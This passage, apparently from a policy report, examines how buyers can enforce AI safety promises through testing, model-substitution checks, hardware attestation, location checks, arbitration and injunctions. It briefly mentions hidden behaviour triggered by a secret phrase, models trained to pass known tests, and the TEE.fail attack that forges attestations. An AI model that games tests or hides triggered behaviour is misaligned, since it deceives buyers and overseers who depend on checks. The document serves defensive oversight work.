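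An inspector who is given access may still learn little about a model. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators in practice mostly check whether a company has suitable procedures. They also warn that looking for patterns in past failures, a normal part of supervision, works badly for AI agents, because one failure is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. Many banks' agents also rely on similar models and may all make the same mistake at once, which a visit to any one bank would not reveal. The UK parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI, which might reveal this shared weakness.

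### What a buyer can test from outside

Buyers don't need permission to test how a model behaves, unless the contract forbids it. The German bank could invent pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex, and compare the scores. A contract can turn such a test into a condition, for example by allowing the bank to leave if a new version gives the two applications clearly different scores in more than 5% of the pairs. The contract needs to name the version tested, because a good result for one model is weak evidence about the provider's next one. The bank should keep some test cases secret, because a provider that knows the test can train its model to pass it.

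Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Statisticians use a rough rule that if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests therefore suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand, but the buyer would need three million to show a rate below one in a million. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase could go undetected in any number of ordinary tests.

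A buyer may also want to know that it is getting the model it paid for, since a provider could save money by quietly switching to a smaller model or a compressed version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the online service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the answers statistically. If the same model produced both sets, they should differ only by chance. Of 31 services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. Some of the differences may have come from software faults or legitimate compression, but customers would not have known about those either.

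Testing against a trusted copy works best for open-weight models, because anyone can obtain the copy. For a closed model, only the provider has one. The French integrator could save answers from its first week and compare later ones with them. That would show that something had changed, but not whether the first week's model was the one in the contract. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that tests using only a model's text struggle to detect subtle substitution, such as sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly answered some customers with Claude suggests that substitution is a practical worry.

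### What needs access inside

Questioning a model will not show how well its provider guards the weights, which tests the provider ran before release or what it left out of the report. An assessor would need to see the provider's systems and records and talk to its staff. The findings from a visit also go out of date, because a provider can change its software several times between annual visits. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, criticised CMMC for focusing too much on "point-in-time assessments", according to SC Media.

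Hardware attestation could provide some of this evidence continuously. It works in four steps:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker, and compares the fingerprint with the one the provider promised.

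If anyone swaps the model, the fingerprint changes. The chip can also keep data encrypted in memory so the data centre's staff cannot read it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips with these features, and cloud companies rent them out, so a buyer could ask for attestation today. But attestation shows only that a particular program is running, and a dangerous model can have a valid fingerprint. It also can't show what happened during training unless the developer recorded that with similar hardware, and methods for doing this are still at the research stage.

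The technology is weakest against the Gulf operator itself. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out remote hackers, but the operator has that access and its government could demand it. Hardware attestation is therefore good evidence of compliance if the operator is merely careless, but much weaker if the operator is hostile.

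Location checks use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a chip a request and gets a signed reply within five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, would need at least 60 milliseconds. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot go faster. The dummy servers in the Megaspeed case would have failed this check because they had no genuine chip to sign the reply.

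This method is simple in theory, but it needs trusted servers near each site, and someone who extracts the chip's key could answer from anywhere. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, but smugglers will not install it. A location check also does not show where the data goes next, so it might not have caught TikTok's mistake about its Chinese servers.

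### Where to bring a claim

If a check reveals a breach, the governing law determines what the contract means, and a separate clause determines who hears the dispute. The winner must then collect, usually in a country where the loser has assets.

The bank's claim against the French integrator is relatively easy to enforce, because EU countries enforce each other's judgments with little formality. For companies further away, arbitration has a large advantage over a court, because the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. Its members include the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and all EU countries. No treaty on ordinary court judgments has comparable reach.

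A court cannot refuse to enforce an arbitration award just because it thinks the arbitrators got the case wrong. It can refuse if, for example, the losing side had no fair chance to present its case, the arbitrators exceeded their powers or the award conflicts with the country's public policy. The public policy exception matters most where governments are involved. If the Gulf operator broke a security promise because its own government ordered it to, a local court might refuse on that ground to enforce an award against it.

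Arbitration also has drawbacks for safety. Hearings and awards are usually confidential, so other customers do not learn when one customer wins. Arbitrators can normally bind only the companies that agreed to the arbitration. If the bank arbitrates against the integrator and the integrator against the model provider, two panels could hear the same facts and disagree, unless the contracts allow the cases to be combined. And if the integrator can recover at most a year's fees, its lawyers may well cost more than that.

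### Stopping a breach

Damages arrive long after a safety failure, so buyers need a way to stop a breach quickly. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop, while the main case is pending, and some arbitration rules provide an emergency arbitrator who can act within days. A foreign court may not enforce an arbitrator's temporary order, because the New York Convention deals with awards rather than temporary orders. Irish law does allow such enforcement, which helps buyers whose contracts send disputes to Dublin. But an order against a provider's Irish subsidiary does not automatically bind the American parent that runs the model.

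The buyer also has to persuade the judge that waiting would do more harm than acting now. The Irish courts showed in the TikTok case that a company's measurable losses can outweigh an uncertain harm to other people. A liability cap may help the buyer. In *AB v CD* (2014), England's Court of Appeal held that a cap can be a reason to grant an injunction, because capped damages might not make up for the loss. Judges are more willing to forbid a specific act, such as moving weights to another site, than to order a company to test its models properly, which they would then have to supervise.

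A buyer can terminate without going to court, by giving notice and stopping its use of the service. But a buyer that terminates without good grounds may itself be in breach, so the contract should list triggers that are easy to prove, such as a missing test report, a refused audit or a failed attestation. These triggers put the burden of proof on the supplier, as in the TikTok case. The threat of termination is credible only if the buyer has another tool ready.

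Contracts can also fix a payment in advance, say €10,000 for each day that an incident report is late. The buyer then doesn't have to prove what the delay cost, which may be impossible if no harm followed. English courts enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and other legal systems have their own limits. The parties should exclude these payments from the general liability cap, because the payments may otherwise use it up quickly.

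### When the injured are outsiders

People harmed by a model often have no contract with the companies that supply it. A rejected loan applicant has no contract with the integrator or the provider, and if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, its patients have no link to the provider. Contract law sometimes protects outsiders anyway. Parties can name third-party beneficiaries, as the SCCs do, and German courts occasionally extend a contract's protection to outsiders whom a breach would foreseeably affect.

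Irish law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts with EU customers, takes a strict view of privity. In 2021 Ireland had to adopt a regulation so that people could enforce the SCCs under Irish law. No such regulation covers safety clauses, so the drafters would have to use a different country's law or a separate signed promise to the people they wanted to protect.

People who are not party to the contract may have stronger claims under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Contracts cannot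 exclude this liability. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan. The loan applicant would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law, and would probably sue the bank.

An outsider can also complain to a regulator. That costs little and can lead to an order that protects everyone. The Uber case began that way, although the drivers had no say in how the regulators ran it.

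### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a safety duty has to pass through four links: from the bank to the integrator, from the integrator to the US provider, from the provider to the Gulf operator, and from the operator to its security contractor. Suppose that each link passes on the duty and checks it properly with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that the duty reaches the end intact is

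0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or about 41%.

A chain of four fairly reliable companies therefore fails more often than it works. Even if each company were 95% reliable, the chain would work only 81% of the time. For the chain to work 90% of the time, each company would have to be about 97% reliable.

Treating the four companies as independent may be too pessimistic. If they all answer to the same strict regulator, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chain could do better than 41%. A direct promise from the contractor to the bank can help even more. If the bank's own check worked 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two routes worked would be about 88%. The direct route accounts for most of that figure, which is a good argument for reporting straight to the final buyer, as the Pentagon's subcontractors do.

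In the second example, a provider can save €2 million by skipping a round of safety tests. The customer has a 10% chance of finding out, and the contract caps liability at €0.5 million. The expected penalty is

10% × €0.5 million = €50,000.

The provider gains €1.95 million on average. Better checking alone can't eliminate this gain, since even certain detection would cost the provider only €0.5 million. Removing the cap alone might not be enough either, because with a 10% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed €20 million. Under American-style triple damages, a loss of about €6.7 million would produce a penalty of that size.

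Most providers don't calculate like this, and many care about safety for its own sake. A provider could also face more than one claim. If a breach became public and 40 customers each recovered the full €0.5 million, the total would be €20 million and the provider would just break even on average. A provider that expected to lose a lot of future business would have another reason to comply. Confidential arbitration weakens both pressures, so a buyer that wants to deter breaches should ask for the right to tell regulators and other customers about a proven breach.

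### The eight duties compared

The table lists the safety duties from the bank's point of view, assuming the tool uses a US provider's model in the Gulf data centre. The last column shows whether the bank or someone else can act before people get hurt.

| Duty | Can the buyer check it? | Could a state block it? | Does a remedy arrive before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Partly. It can repeat tests of behaviour, but needs the provider's records to see what the provider tested | Possibly, by making the results secret | Yes, if the bank refuses to use a version without a report |
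| Security of model weights | No, unless an assessor gets inside | Yes, by demanding access | No, because nobody can recall stolen weights |
| Incident notice | Only if the incident comes to light some other way | Yes, with a secrecy order | Seldom, because the bank learns of the missing notice too late |
| Notice of model changes | Partly. Repeated tests can show that something changed | Yes, by ordering a sudden withdrawal | Yes, if the old version or a tested replacement is available |
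| Use restrictions | For its own staff and the integrator, mostly. For the provider's other customers, no | Yes, by pressing the provider to drop them | Sometimes, because the provider can close an account |
| Logging | Yes, for its own logs. It has to ask for the suppliers' logs | Rarely, though it could seize the logs | No, since logs mainly help afterwards |
| Access for auditors | Yes, because a refusal is obvious | Yes, by keeping inspectors out | Yes, if a refusal lets the bank suspend the service |
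| Shutdown or withdrawal | Yes for its own use. It cannot see every copy elsewhere | Yes for the model, by requiring the provider to keep supplying it. Hardly for the bank's own use | Yes for the bank's own use, if someone notices the danger in time |
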